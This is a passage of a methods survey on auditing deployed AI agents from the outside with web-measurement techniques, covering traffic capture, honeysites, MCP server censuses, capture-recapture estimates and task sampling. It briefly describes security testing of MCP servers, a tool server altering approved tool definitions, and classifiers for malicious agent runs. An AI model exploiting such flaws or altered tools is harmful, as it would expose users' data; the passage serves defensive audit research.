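# Auditing deployed AI agents from the outside with web-measurement methods

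## What outside researchers can observe about a deployed agent

An AI agent is a deployed system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or an outside service. People use agents to compare prices, book tables, fill in forms and write software. An agent handles the data a task requires, which can include an address, a login or the contents of an open page, and passes some of it to other organisations. The agent's provider, meaning the company or project that operates or publishes it, can log every step if it runs the agent on its own servers. Regulators, academics and journalists generally have no access to those logs, so outside audits must rely on evidence that anyone could collect: network traffic, visits to websites, calls to tools and published code.

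Most of the methods come from web measurement. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in that field have loaded large numbers of websites and recorded which companies track the visitor. How well their techniques work on agents depends on what an agent does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer.

### The agent loop

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) asked eight commercial browser agents, which operate a web browser for a user, to look at a listing page and "find the cheapest price of shoes". They describe the software around the browser as running a loop that begins after the user gives an instruction. The software describes the current page to the model, receives the model's choice of action (click a link, type into a box, go to another address), executes that action, and then either stops or starts again with the new page.

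In the shoe task, the agent first receives a page with two links, one to sneakers and one to dress shoes, each on a different domain. The model chooses a link, and the browser requests the page and returns a price. The agent gets the other price the same way, then answers. An outsider may be able to see the page requests but can only infer the decision between them, which happens inside the model.

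Agents without a browser run the same kind of loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which works on the user's machine.

### Where the browser and the model run

An agent's browser and model can each run on the user's device or on remote servers, which the provider typically controls. Seven of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues studied worked only with off-device models, while the eighth, Browser Use, allows either. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a similar split for agents in general, with the model often on a remote server and the surrounding software running locally with access to the user's files. Outside researchers therefore usually can't examine the model directly, and what they can observe depends mainly on where the browser runs.

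Browser agents commonly run either on the user's machine or in the cloud. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven, of which five ran locally (Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern) and two in the cloud (ChatGPT Agent and Manus). With a local browser, requests to websites and page descriptions sent to the model both leave from the user's machine, so a researcher who owns the machine can record them. With a cloud browser, the user's machine exchanges data only with the provider. Websites and any trackers on their pages communicate with a browser on the provider's servers, which the researcher cannot instrument.

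A single agent can access the web both directly from the user's device and through remote servers. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic of locally run agents and matched it to the agents' session logs. When the coding agent Claude Code ran a web search, it delegated the search to the model's servers, so the device mostly exchanged traffic with those servers. When it fetched a specific page, the device itself looked up the domain and downloaded the content. An auditor who counted the domains the device contacted would therefore see the fetched page's domain but miss any sites contacted by the search.

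### The web census

In this field, a census is a measurement that tries to cover every member of a population, or a very large ranked part of it, with one automated procedure. A web census loads each site on a list in the same way in an instrumented browser, records every request the browser makes, and identifies which organisation owns each receiving domain.

The model for this kind of work is a crawl that Englehardt and Narayanan ran from Princeton in January 2016 and reported in *Online Tracking* (2016). They set out to visit the homepages of the top one million sites in the Alexa popularity ranking, using OpenWPM, their open-source tool for automating a full Firefox browser. OpenWPM recorded web traffic through a proxy and script activity through a browser extension, and it restarted browsers that crashed. Each visit lasted until the page had loaded or 90 seconds had passed, with no clicking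 or scrolling. Twenty browsers ran in parallel on one rented cloud machine for 14 days. The crawl reached 917,261 sites and made over 90 million requests.

Englehardt and Narayanan sorted the recipients into first parties, the sites a user visits directly, and third parties, such as the advertising networks embedded in those sites. They found more than 81,000 third parties present on at least two sites, but only 123 present on more than 1% of sites. Google owned 12 of the 20 most common third-party domains. This count relies on a table that maps domains to organisations, which becomes outdated as companies change hands. Oracle, for example, had entered the top group by buying two tracking companies. A crawler that compares only domain names will also make small errors, such as treating a zoom.com cookie on zoom.us as a third party's.

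Visiting only homepages made a million visits feasible but undercounted third parties. When Englehardt and Narayanan added four inner pages per site for the top 10,000 sites, the average number of third parties rose from 22 to 34. They therefore presented their figures as a lower bound on the tracking a real user would encounter.

OpenWPM became a standard tool. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch, 2022) counted at least 76 studies that had used it, but also showed that websites can easily tell it from an ordinary browser.

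*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) measured the use of a set of browser functions that Google had offered as an alternative to tracking cookies. The crawler visited the top 10,000 sites in the Tranco ranking every week from June 2025 to January 2026, using one fixed version of Chrome. It loaded each site before interacting with the consent banner, and again after accepting or refusing where it could find the button. Between about 7,400 and 8,400 sites loaded successfully each week. The sample is a hundredth of the size of the 2016 list, but repeating the crawl showed change over time. Use of one function, Shared Storage, fell from about 20% of sites in the first week to almost none in the last.

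This method has three main threats to validity. The first is bot detection, the techniques websites use to identify automated visitors. The second is cloaking, which means showing observers different content or behaviour depending on who they appear to be. The third is sampling bias, which arises when the agents, sites or tasks in a study differ systematically from the ones its conclusions are about. Grib and colleagues acknowledge the first two in their own crawl, and rely on weekly repetition and large numbers of sites to reduce their effects.

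### Four observation points

A web census records activity only in the browser, but an agent's activity is spread over several machines, and an outside researcher can record it from four places.

| Observation point | What it reveals | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's device | Domains the agent contacts from that machine and, if the researcher can decrypt the traffic, what it sends them | Anything a cloud browser or the model's servers fetch; what the provider does with the data later |
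| Researcher's website | Pages the agent opens, what it clicks and types, how its browser presents itself, for local and cloud agents alike | Visits to other sites; traffic between agent and provider; the user's instruction |
| Tool server | Names, arguments and results of the tool calls that reach that server | The conversation, the model's reasoning, calls to other servers |
| Published code and manifests | Tools on offer, default settings, destinations written into the code | Whether anyone runs the code, and with what data; closed parts of the product |

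If the agent in the shoe errand runs locally, a decrypted traffic log from the user's device would contain the listing page, the two shops, any trackers on their pages and the upload of page content to the model. Such uploads are routine among AI browser assistants, which are closely related extensions that answer questions about the page a user is viewing. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) captured the traffic of ten and found assistants sending page content, often the whole page, to their own servers. One of them, Merlin, also sent the user's raw query to Google Analytics.

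Researchers can learn much less from the device log without decryption. Li and colleagues gave 13 existing traffic classifiers only the direction, timing and length of packets. The best of them identified which of five kinds of task an agent was doing 72.7% of the time. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, even though all 13 scored above 90% accuracy at separating malicious from benign runs. Accuracy was a poor measure because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would have scored 90.4%.

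The same errand appears to the website's owner as a series of page views. Researchers call a site built to record such visits a honeysite. Wang and colleagues gave every visitor to theirs a private subpage with a random ten-character address, so that they could match each recorded click and keystroke to a known agent. One version of the shoe pages built by Ukani and colleagues withholds the price until the visitor enters an email address, then records whether the agent supplies one and whether it is the user's. The site's owner cannot see what the agent does on other sites, such as a rival shop open in another tab.

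A tool server can observe an agent's requests when the agent asks a shop's service for prices instead of reading its web pages. Agents usually make these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called an MCP server. The shop's server would receive a search call, perhaps with a shoe size and a price limit, and return a list. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what records of such calls reveal, using 1,000 invented users and real tools from 25 servers. Language models that read the tool calls from one complete task guessed users' personal attributes correctly 26.25% of the time, against 17.97% without the calls. Linking one user's tasks across travel, health, shopping and career learning raised the figure to 32.77%. A single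 server's records reveal less than a complete task's, because the server receives only its own share of the calls.

An auditor who does not operate the server sees less. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) divides what is visible into three layers: the server's catalogue entry, the signals it returns once a client connects, and its list of tools, if it shows that list without a login. Some MCP servers run locally instead. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that an agent can launch one as a program on the user's own machine and communicate with it there. The evidence is then on that machine, starting with the configuration file that declares the server.

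The fourth observation point is the source code of an open agent, which researchers can read without running the agent. For the shoe task, the code could show which browser the agent launches and how it describes pages to the model, but not whether it ever opened the dress shoes. Even a value set in the code can be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared the delay between keystrokes set in the code of two open-source agents with the delay they measured on their site. Skyvern's code sets 10 milliseconds, and they measured 9.52. Browser Use's code sets 18, and they measured 5.31, probably because the browser held events back and then processed them in bursts. The other five agents in their study publish no source code to compare.

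Researchers can get close to a census of agent tools by collecting published code. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 MCP tools from public repositories and used download counts to estimate their popularity. Download counts are a rough measure of use because outside researchers can't see whether an agent called a tool after it was downloaded.

### Why an agent is harder to census than a website

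Researchers can observe some of a website's behavior just by loading it in a browser. Of the 60 peer-reviewed OpenWPM studies that Krumnow and colleagues reviewed, 48 involved no interaction with pages. Researchers studying an agent have to give it a task, and both the choice of task and its wording affect the result. For example, Amazon's Nova Act clicked no links on the shoe page until Ukani and colleagues rewrote the prompt to specify which button to press.

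The task also makes it harder to tell first parties from third parties. In a crawl, the first party is the site on the list. In the shoe errand, the user names the listing page and the agent picks the shops, so Ukani and colleagues put the shops on separate domains and treated them as sites the user had not indicated they trusted. An auditor who counts third parties has to decide how to classify such sites before collecting data. Under a strict rule, the first parties are the provider and the site the user named, and every shop the agent found is a third party.

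Running agent tasks is also slow and expensive. One OpenWPM browser crawled about 3,500 sites a day, and renting the machine for the whole million-site crawl cost roughly $150 at the price Englehardt and Narayanan quote. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study typically needed up to three minutes per task, which is about 500 tasks a day for one agent running continuously. Li and colleagues spent $2,176.50 to collect 3,114 runs, or about 70 cents each, so a million runs would cost about $700,000.

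One run per agent is not enough. A language model samples each next word from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different output, and an agent may open two shoe pages today and only one tomorrow. Websites also vary between visits, but a researcher measuring them can hold the browser constant, as Grib and colleagues did for six months.

Deployed agents often change without notice. Some of the products that Ukani and colleagues tested have no version number, so the researchers reported the test date. One of these products, Browserbase's Director, ran a browser 16 major versions out of date in September 2025 and a current one by mid-November. An agent's tools can also change. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the operator of an MCP server can alter a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and that the protocol gives the agent's software no built-in way to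 detect the change.

Finally, an agent may act on the world. Stein estimates from download counts that tools that change something, by editing a file, sending an email or moving money, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Repeating a purchase or a forum post leaves another order or message behind, whereas reloading a homepage has almost no effect on its owner. Li and colleagues therefore ran their harmless but state-changing tasks against simulated services on their own machines. This protects bystanders but doesn't show how the agent behaves with a real shop.

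## Building the list of agents to audit

A web census starts from a ready-made list of domains, such as the Alexa ranking that Englehardt and Narayanan crawled. No comparable list of agents exists, so an auditor has to assemble one from indexes, stores, code hosts and internet scans. This list is the sampling frame, from which the auditor draws agents to test. If the agents missing from it behave differently from the listed ones, the audit has coverage bias, which careful testing of each agent cannot correct.

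### Deciding what to count

Depending on the question they address, some audits count products, such as ChatGPT Agent, and others count the components that agents use, such as MCP servers and skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds a capability to an agent. Components are more numerous than products and often easier to list.

| Population | One unit | Question it can answer |
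| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | A named agent | What do the best-known agents do with data? |
| Store listings | An entry in a marketplace | What might a person browsing this store install? |
| Skills | A distinct package | What are developers publishing for agents to run? |
| Reachable tool servers | An MCP server that answers over the internet | What can a stranger contact today? |

Results for one population don't apply to another. If 10% of the skills in a store leak data, the share of agents that leak data could be far higher or lower, because one agent may load many skills and many skills may have no users.

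Even within one population, the choice of unit matters because one publisher can have several listings. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 skill listings, found an average of 4.1 listings per publisher in its sample from one marketplace and 1.7 in its sample from another. It therefore treats its rates for the first marketplace as closer to rates per publisher than per skill.

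### What website rankings showed

Web researchers have long used popularity rankings to choose which sites to study. *Tranco* (2018) counted 133 leading security studies from the previous four years that did so. Attackers have reasons to manipulate such rankings, partly because some security tools treat popular domains as safe. The paper proposed the Tranco ranking, which changes by 0.6% a day and takes at least four times as much effort to manipulate as the older lists.

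A steadier ranking still contains only popular sites. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) repeated several published studies with different lists and found that top lists generally overstate results for the wider web, often by a factor of ten. Some lists also changed enough from day to day to make the results unstable. A crawl of the top 10,000 sites therefore describes only those sites on the date of the list.

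In agent stores, star, download and use counts take the place of rank, and auditors have handled them differently. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* sampled 50 servers from each of three levels of use on Smithery, a large MCP registry (the top 50, ranks 201 to 250, and ranks 1,001 to 1,050), so the most popular servers don't dominate the sample. *Beyond Maliciousness* left out both the most popular skills, which others already examine, and the unused ones, so its rates describe the middle of the market. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) crawled one skill marketplace partly in random order to avoid favouring entries that rank high or come early in the alphabet.

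### Curated indexes

A curated index is the smallest kind of frame and the easiest to check. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found 95 candidates by searching with language models and compared these with other lists, including a directory of more than 600 agents and products. They also consulted two experts on the Chinese market.

An agent qualified only if it could work with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks. It also needed one sign of impact: at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 GitHub stars for open-source projects), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry safety initiatives. It had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The agents that met these criteria were 12 chat applications,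 5 browser agents and 13 business workflow agents.

An auditor could test all 30 agents and avoid sampling error. But the selection criteria favour large companies and exclude narrow coding agents and products that a company uses only internally. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that 7 of the 30 publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let websites recognise them. That proportion would be a poor estimate for the directory of 600 because the 30 are well-known products.

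### Stores, registries and code hosts

Marketplaces have far more listings, but many are duplicates. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 414,733 records from 17 MCP marketplaces. Of these, 368,754 pointed to a valid code repository, but they covered only 124,267 unique projects, or about three listings per project. One marketplace supplied 137,327 records, while another supplied 15,049, of which only 57 were valid.

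The share of dead or worthless entries depends on the auditor's definition. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, accepted 43% of the server records on MCP.so, a large marketplace. Tang and colleagues accepted 89% of their records from the same site. Guo and colleagues discarded abandoned projects, templates and copies with no new work, whereas Tang and colleagues removed repositories that were inaccessible, empty or contained only documentation. These different rules probably explain most of the gap, although the data are also about a year apart.

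Stores also make complete lists hard to obtain. Some cap the number of search results or block automated visitors. OpenAI's GPT Store had no full index when Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar studied it for *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024). Guo and colleagues retrieved 18% more entries by varying their search terms and spreading requests over several network addresses.

Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, searched five directories, six package registries and code, and found 78,302 candidate servers. They warn that this count describes their dataset, not the MCP population, and they have not yet measured how many candidates are MCP servers.

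That check matters most for lists built from code hosts, where keyword searches return many irrelevant projects. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) looked for applications that connect to MCP servers, a group that includes many agents. Their 46 GitHub searches returned 21,355 repositories, and they kept 6,994 after removing small and unpopular ones. They read a random sample of 68 and found that only 21 were the kind of application they wanted. The others included servers, programming libraries and a computer vision tutorial.

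A language model then classified all the candidates. On the 68 that had been labelled by hand, it found 19 of the 21 applications (90.5% recall) and made no false identifications (100% precision). After a further manual check, the final list had 1,723 applications. The recall estimate is based on only 21 applications and doesn't account for any that the 46 searches missed.

If an audit involves running the software, the list shrinks again, because some programs won't run. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 113,927 MCP servers, of which 64,611 were unique, and got slightly more than 37,288 running well enough to test. Servers that are hard to install may differ from those that start easily, so results from the runnable servers may not hold for the rest.

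### Scanning for live servers

Internet scans find running servers by sending requests to many public addresses and recording which ones answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two scan databases for traces of MCP and got 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

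*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined scanning with most of the other kinds of list. It drew candidates from eleven sources: public logs of website security certificates, the code and model hosts GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, three MCP directories (Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP) and three scan databases (Censys, FOFA and Shodan). Padilla merged candidates that had the same domain and path, then confirmed each server by completing the protocol's opening exchange with it.

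| Run in July 2026 | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four runs confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with automated attacks that stopped short of causing damage, reviewed the strongest signals by hand and reported 68 flaws. In one case, a document search tool passed a user's text unchecked into a database query. The other 226 servers had rejected the test messages, replied in an unusable format or gone offline. Padilla acknowledges that these servers may have differed in security from the ones tested, so the 68 flaws don't provide a rate for all 640.

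Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews and test runs, but the scan may have missed some servers that were still running. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the number of candidates rose by only 13%, which suggests that the share of live servers the procedure found varied. The 41.6% is better read as an upper limit on the share of servers that closed. An auditor should test servers soon after listing them and record both dates.

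Coverage bias also affects one of the study's main findings, that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant access. The test excluded many protected servers because they answered the opening message with a login error. Among Zhou and colleagues' 7,973 servers, 30% used OAuth, 29% required a fixed key or token and 41% required no credentials. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, 63 of the 76 reachable servers required a login. Most of these were on Smithery, which puts its own login system in front of the servers it hosts.

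### Why one count is 640 and another 21,000

Censys, which runs one of the eleven sources, reports a much larger total than Padilla's in *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026). It began scanning for MCP on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services by 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Because the scan was new, part of that rise probably came from finding servers that already existed.

Most of the gap comes from how the two projects searched. Padilla's study never had more than 4,110 candidates in one run, so it could not have found 21,000. It queried Censys and FOFA by hostname and took at most 500 results per Censys query, whereas 61.5% of the services in Censys' April data answered at a bare IP address. Excluding those still leaves 4,823 services, more than seven times Padilla's total, so searching by hostname explains only part of the difference. The cap on results, the exclusion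 of servers that required a login, and closures between May and July would all have reduced the number further.

The counts also use different units. Censys counted services, and a single address hosted 177 of them. About 43% of services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, which suggests that many are copies of the same software. Padilla describes 640 as a lower bound. Neither count includes servers that run locally on users' machines, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

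| Count | Source | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 124,267 | Tang and colleagues | Unique projects with available code |
| 64,611 | Chen and colleagues | Unique servers collected, over half of them runnable |
| More than 21,000 | Censys | Services found by scanning |
| 7,973 | Zhou and colleagues | Live servers found through scan databases |
| 640 | Padilla | Servers confirmed in at least one of four runs |

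All five counts date from 2026, and each could be correct for its own definition of an MCP server.

### Merging lists of skills

Combining several stores improves coverage and exposes duplicates and dead entries. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) merged skills from three marketplaces and GitHub into a list of 238,180 unique skills.

| Source | Indexed | Retrieved | Added to the merged list |
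| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 16,755 |
| SkillsDirectory | 32,896 | 17,611 | 17,611 |
| Skills.sh | 79,735 | 125,928 | 112,231 |
| GitHub | 142,824 | 136,095 | 91,583 |

The last column credits each shared skill to only one source, so skills credited to ClawHub may also have appeared elsewhere. About a third of the skills retrieved from GitHub were already on the merged list, which is unsurprising because Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly point to code on GitHub.

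The Skills.sh index did not match the repositories it pointed to. The team could retrieve only 55,366 of its 79,735 listed skills, but the repositories held another 77,456 that the crawl of the listings had not retrieved. Across the marketplaces, 21,800 listed skills had disappeared from their repositories, and 188 repositories had become private or required a login. The crawl also missed 13,304 skills from SkillsDirectory because it omitted one large collection. Deleted skills may differ from surviving ones, for instance if a developer withdrew them after a complaint, so an auditor should report how many entries were lost at each stage and why.

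The number of unique skills depends on how an auditor identifies duplicates. Holzbauer and colleagues compared content hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if any character changes. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a copy of an Anthropic skill that differed from the original by one inserted line. The two had different hashes, so an exact comparison treated them as unrelated, although their text similarity was about 0.98 out of 1. Matching by name can instead merge unrelated skills that share a name. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) matched skills by name and kept the version with the most stars, which reduced 5,410 skills to 4,061.

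Search methods can also inflate the raw total. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) searched four marketplaces with 110 keywords and collected 775,790 results. Only 29,416 skills remained after removing duplicates within each marketplace, probably because many skills matched several keywords. Removing duplicates across marketplaces left 25,139.

Auditors should count each skill once when estimating how many distinct skills contain a flaw, but keep every listing, including copies, when estimating how often a person browsing a store would come across the flaw.

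### Estimating how many agents the lists missed

Auditors can use the overlap between two lists of agents to estimate how many agents are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark a batch of animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose list A has 900 agents, list B has 600 and 300 appear on both. The auditor has seen 900 + 600 − 300 = 1,200 different agents. Half of the agents on B are also on A. If B is a fair test of A's coverage, then A contains half of all agents and the total is about 1,800. The Chapman estimator adjusts this calculation slightly to reduce its bias in small samples. For lists of size a and b that share m agents, it is:

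N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The estimated total is 901 × 601 / 301 − 1, or about 1,798 agents, so roughly 598 are on neither list. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 1,680 to 1,915 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the population doesn't change between the lists, that the auditor matches entries correctly and that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. Agent lists usually violate the last assumption, because popular agents tend to appear on both. The following invented population would produce the same two lists.

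| | Existing agents | On A | On B | On both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular | 500 | 400 | 300 | 240 |
| Obscure | 2,500 | 500 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 3,000 | 900 | 600 | 300 |

Half of the agents on list B are popular, compared with one in six of all agents. List A covers popular agents well, so checking it against B makes A seem to include half of the population when it includes only 30%. The resulting estimate of 1,798 agents is about 1,200 too low, and the 95% interval lies far below the true number because it accounts only for chance.

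If the auditor can sort agents by popularity, estimating each group separately removes most of the bias. In this example, the Chapman formula gives about 500 popular and 2,471 obscure agents, for a total of 2,971. Real agents would still vary in popularity within each group, so some bias would remain. Lists that copy from each other, or from the same code host, lower the estimate in the same way.

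Other errors raise the estimate. If the auditor fails to recognise 30 of the 300 agents that appear on both lists, perhaps because of a mistyped web address, the estimate rises from 1,798 to 1,997. The estimate also rises when the lists cover different parts of the market, because they then overlap less than they would by chance.

Padilla's last two runs confirmed 464 and 296 servers, with 271 in common, which gives a Chapman estimate of about 507. That is lower than the 640 servers Padilla had seen over the four runs, and far below Censys' 21,000. Both runs used the same eleven sources, so a server that couldn't be found through those sources was likely to be missed both times. Servers that had closed before 21 July could not appear in either run. At best, 507 is an estimate of how many servers this procedure could have found around that date.

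### Private agents and unused listings

Capture-recapture cannot estimate the number of agents that have no chance of appearing on any list. Public directories don't include the agents and tool servers that companies run on internal networks. These may handle more sensitive data than public agents do. Zhou and colleagues found one such server only because its operator had left it open by mistake, exposing more than 5,000 customer records. An audit based on public lists should therefore limit its conclusions to publicly available agents, since a larger sample from the same lists would not reveal the private ones.

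A list can also be full of entries that hardly anyone uses. Of the 133,149 skills in the dataset behind *From Anatomy to Smells*, 58,311 had at least ten downloads a week, so a random sample of all the listings would consist mostly of skills below that level. Auditors could use such a sample to describe what developers publish, but they would need a measure of use to describe what users experience, especially since downloads are concentrated in a small share of skills.

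Measures of use are also incomplete. Tounoussi and colleagues searched public code for configuration files that tell an agent which MCP servers to load. They found 9,200 server declarations and could match 5,975 of them to a server on their list. A declaration is better evidence of interest than a store listing, but it shows only that someone set the server up, and the search misses agents configured in private code.

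## Choosing tasks and running agents so that results reflect real use

An auditor samples tasks as well as agents, because the same agent will contact different sites and hand over different data when it summarises an article than when it books a flight. A poor choice of tasks can bias the results as badly as a poor list of agents.

| Source of tasks | What the results support | What they leave open |
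| --- | --- | --- |
| Data on what people use agents for | How often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use | What happens in rare tasks |
| Sensitive cases chosen on purpose | Whether a behaviour occurs where it could do most harm | How common it is overall |
| Fixed probes given to every agent | How agents differ, or how one changes over time | How often people would meet the behaviour |

### Drawing tasks from usage data

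Some of the most detailed public data on browser agents come from Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and its built-in agent. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, classified the requests of 100,000 agent users between July and October 2025. Productivity tasks made up 36% of requests, learning 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Ten of the 90 task types accounted for 55% of requests, so a fairly short list of tasks can cover much of ordinary use.

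An auditor who wanted 100 tasks could take 36 from productivity, 21 from learning and so on. The auditor would still have to turn each category into instructions with a site and some details, and the data can help in choosing the sites. The five most common sites accounted for 97% of video requests but only 35% of requests about shopping for services, so a few sites would be enough for video tasks, while tasks about shopping for services would need many.

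The data exclude business and government customers, logged-out users, incognito requests and anyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. People who are careful about privacy are probably underrepresented, which is a problem for a privacy audit. Users with access from the first day were 4.3% of Comet users but made 18.9% of agent requests, so the data also weight early users heavily. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity, and outsiders can't check the underlying records.

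Other providers' figures differ, partly because they count different things. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of about a million tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls gives long jobs more weight. A coding session with 200 file edits counts 200 times, while a restaurant booking might count five times. An auditor who wants a sample of typical requests should count each request once.

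Usage categories can also be too broad. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of workers with measures built from chat logs, and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities shared by many occupations. A category such as "summarise information" could cover both a recipe and a medical report, which carry very different privacy risks.

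Task weights go out of date quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that active users of OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. A task list from 2025 would probably contain too much programming for a 2026 audit of Codex.

Where no usage data exist, auditors can draw tasks from the uses that providers advertise. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviewed the marketed uses of 102 commercial agents and asked 31 people to try representative tasks on two of them, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but ran into significant usability problems. Tasks taken from marketing are a fair test of what providers promise, but people may use the products for something else.

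### Sensitive cases and fixed probes

Random sampling works badly for sensitive tasks because they are rare. If 1% of requests concern health, a random draw of 100 tasks will contain no health tasks 37% of the time. An auditor who cares about health data should choose such tasks deliberately, using invented patients and symptoms. Pairing each task with a neutral version, such as buying sunscreen instead of insulin from the same pharmacy, can help show whether the agent treats sensitive data differently.

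If an agent sent a diagnosis to an advertising company in 6 of 20 runs, that would matter even if users rarely gave it that task. But the 30% rate applies only to that task. An auditor who includes sensitive tasks in an overall rate must first reduce their weight to match their share of real use.

Fixed probes, such as the shoe errand that Ukani and colleagues used, give every agent the same instruction and the same pages, so differences in the results come from the agents or from chance. But probes work only for agents that can finish them. Wang and colleagues left out Google's Project Mariner partly because it couldn't complete their tasks, so their comparison covers only agents above a certain level of ability.

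### How many times to repeat a task

Because agents vary between runs, a single run can easily miss a data flow. Suppose an agent sends the user's email address to an advertising company in 20% of runs. The chance of missing this is 80% in one run, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% in two runs, and so on. For a data flow that occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

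| Share of runs with the flow | Seen in 1 run | Seen in 5 runs | Seen in 10 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

Not seeing a behavior in ten runs is weak evidence that an agent never does it. A flow that occurs in a fifth of runs has about an 11% chance of not appearing in any of the ten, and one that occurs in a twentieth of runs has about a 60% chance.

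A deployed agent's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) repeatedly gave browser agents an online survey, and Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30 attempts. A researcher who tried it only once would most likely have concluded that the agent doesn't complete the survey.

Overall success rates vary less from run to run than results for single tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports running a full set of tasks three times with each of two models, and the overall success rates had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports somewhat more variation. Over ten runs of six agent setups on programming tasks, scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs can have nearly the same success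 rate but disagree on many individual tasks.

That study counts the tasks that succeeded in at least one of three runs and those that succeeded in all three. An auditor can do the same with data flows, counting those that appear in at least one run to learn whether an agent can send data somewhere, and those that appear in every run to learn whether it does so consistently. More runs raise the first count and lower the second, so both counts are hard to interpret without the number of runs.

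An auditor with a fixed budget has to divide it between repeating tasks and adding new ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. An auditor could estimate it from a pilot of, say, 20 tasks run ten times each. When the correlation is low, one run reveals little about a task, but when it is close to 1, repeats mostly agree and the money is better spent on new tasks.

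Another approach is to repeat a task until further runs reveal nothing new. *Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web* (2016) used this method to settle on five visits per website. It works for common behaviour, but if a flow occurs in 5% of runs, five runs have a 77% chance of missing it.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be if they share an account. Perplexity began giving selected users a major update to Comet's agent on 23 October 2025 and released it to everyone on 6 November. If an update like that added a data flow and reached 20% of accounts, 14 runs on one account would have only a 20% chance of revealing the flow, while one run on each of 14 accounts would have a 96% chance. Auditors should therefore spread repeats over several accounts and days, and between runs clear any memory the agent keeps.

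Repeating tasks soon becomes expensive. Running 100 tasks fourteen times each on eight agents takes 11,200 runs, which would cost about $7,800 at the 70 cents a run that Li and colleagues paid. One compromise is to run most tasks a few times and repeat many times only the sensitive ones, where missing a flow would matter most.

### How earlier crawls compared with human browsing

Repeating a test reduces chance variation, but it can't correct systematic differences between the test and real use. Web researchers have looked for such differences by comparing their crawlers with people, and their results at first seem to conflict.

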